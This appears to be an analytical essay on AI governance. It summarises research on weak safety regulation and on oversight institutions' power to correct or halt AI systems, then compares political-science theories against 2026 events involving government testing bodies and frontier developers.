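### Recent research on AI governance

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* applies related ideas to AI with a formal model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* does so with case studies.

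Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a variant of the principal-agent problem. A company first builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, such as a healthcare firm, then adapts it. Each can invest in safety and performance. They divide the revenue r, so if the developer's share is δ and the two companies' costs are k₁ and k₂, their profits are:

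- Developer: δr − k₁
- Specialist: (1 − δ)r − k₂

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, some weak safety rule aimed at the specialist makes the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. In an invented example, the developer brings safety up to 6 without regulation and the specialist raises it to 10. If a law then requires the specialist's product to reach 9, the developer might stop at 4, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the final product could end up at 9. Suitable minimum standards for both companies can instead raise both safety and the companies' profits, because neither has to fear that the other will leave it to do all the work.

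The model covers compulsory standards with strict penalties, so it can't show whether voluntary testing works. It does suggest checking whether developers that expect government testers to find flaws do less testing of their own, instead of strengthening their safeguards in advance. The model also represents safety as a number that a regulator can set a minimum for, but real testers often can't tell how dangerous an AI model is.

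In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements against standards drawn from political theory. The UK institute fails on corrigibility (here, the authority to correct or halt an AI system) because it can't compel a developer to do anything. Its accountability is adequate because it publishes evaluations and Parliament can question it. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI is strong on both counts, partly because the agency can recall products.

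These ratings support the view that formal powers matter, but they are one person's judgements using his own framework. Rost also acknowledges that his six cases can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. He says evidence against his argument would include strong accountability and corrigibility in a case where the AI far exceeded its overseers' abilities.

Rost's claim that no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model now looks out of date, because the June 2026 controls led Anthropic to withdraw two. The controls give the United States a power to halt models, but a private letter with no stated reason would score badly on Rost's test of legitimacy, which calls for public justifications.

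### The theories compared

| Theory | Prediction | What happened | Fit | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete contracts | The model's owner decides what the agreement leaves open | Developers usually set launch dates, but US controls took Fable 5 offline | Good for Britain, partial for the US | State powers outside the agreement |
| Principal and agent | Superiors prevail over the testing body | The US centre largely stopped publishing when officials told it to | Good inside government | Developers, whose authority doesn't come from the state |
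| Responsive regulation | Sanctions rise and fall in steps | Controls on Fable 5 came suddenly but ended in stages | Poor on the way up, fair on the way down | Disputes between officials |
| Orchestration | Weak governments rely on helpers, who may be willing but incapable | Britain relies on volunteers, but capable developers sometimes gave no early access | Partial | Direct testing without an intermediary |
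| Voluntary clubs | Members gain a visible mark | Some members are public; most terms and many results are secret | Poor | Fear of the state |
| Co-production | Both sides' contributions are necessary | Joint work repaired safeguards; governments tested some public models alone | Good for repairs, partial for testing | Who decides on release |
| Resource dependence | The side with fewer alternatives gives way | British officials dropped their request for weights, though they didn't need them | Fairly good for Britain | Threats unrelated to testing |
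| Shadow of hierarchy | Developers cooperate more with states that can punish them | Anthropic promised the US more access after the controls | Good for the US | Cooperation with states that can't punish |
| Obsolescing bargain | A host state gains power after a company invests | No known case of Britain using an investment to win better access | Untested | Models that companies can copy and move |
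| Regulatory capture | Industry steers testing away from the public interest | No known case of a softened finding | Unproven | Pressure from politicians |

### Predictions that the record cannot separate

Incomplete contracts theory and resource dependence theory both predict that the developer will decide when testers see its model, the first because the developer owns the model and the second because testers can't get it anywhere else. These two conditions normally occur together, but the theories' predictions would differ if two developers had equally capable models and one withheld its own. Resource dependence predicts that the developer withholding its model would win fewer concessions because testers would need it less, even though it would still own the model. The UK institute was in a roughly similar position when it had GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Because most of the terms are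 secret, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic lost any influence as a result.

The shadow of hierarchy and club theory both explain why more developers signed agreements in May 2026. The developers may have feared compulsory testing, wanted a better reputation, or both. If many developers joined the August framework without announcing it, that would be evidence for the shadow of hierarchy, because they would get little public credit for joining, but a researcher would need the list of participants to check.

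The shadow of hierarchy also overlaps with responsive regulation, since both predict that Anthropic would cooperate more after the export controls. But responsive regulation expects the government to escalate through intermediate steps, while the shadow of hierarchy needs only a believable threat. The lack of known intermediate steps therefore counts only against responsive regulation.

Principal-agent theory and capture theory could both explain the US centre's silence. The reported instruction from White House officials is direct evidence for principal-agent theory. Capture is still possible, because industry could have influenced those officials, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

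### Whether to combine the theories

Each theory fits only part of the record, so it makes sense to try combining them. Abbott and colleagues combine delegation and orchestration, which they regard as the ends of a continuum. A government can move along this continuum over time. British colonial rule in Sierra Leone began by supporting local rulers and ended by suppressing those who refused to cooperate. American policy on AI moved from voluntary agreements in 2024 to export controls in 2026, and a theory of only one of these stages would not explain the change.

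One objection to combining theories is that a large enough collection can explain anything. Suppose each of the ten theories in the table had a 30% chance of fitting any given event by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Finding a theory that fits an event after it has happened is therefore very weak evidence for the combination.

A combination can avoid this if it assigns theories to decisions in advance. One version, based on the fits in the table, would be:

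- Co-production governs repairs to safeguards, which need both the testers' findings and the developer's engineers.
- Incomplete contracts govern early access and launch dates where the state has no power it can readily use against the developer. The shadow of hierarchy governs them where it does.
- Principal-agent theory governs publication by a testing body, so its political superiors decide.

This combination would be less credible if the UK institute, without new powers, delayed a major launch by months against the developer's wishes, or if the US centre resumed regular reports while the White House opposed them. The events of 2026 can't serve as a test, because anybody choosing these assignments afterwards would naturally make them match those events.

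The European Union could provide a test, because its AI Office has legal powers that the UK institute lacks. The combination predicts that developers will give the office better access than they give the UK institute, at least once they believe it will use those powers. That condition could be used to excuse any failed prediction, so a researcher should set a deadline beforehand, such as one year after the first fine against a frontier developer.
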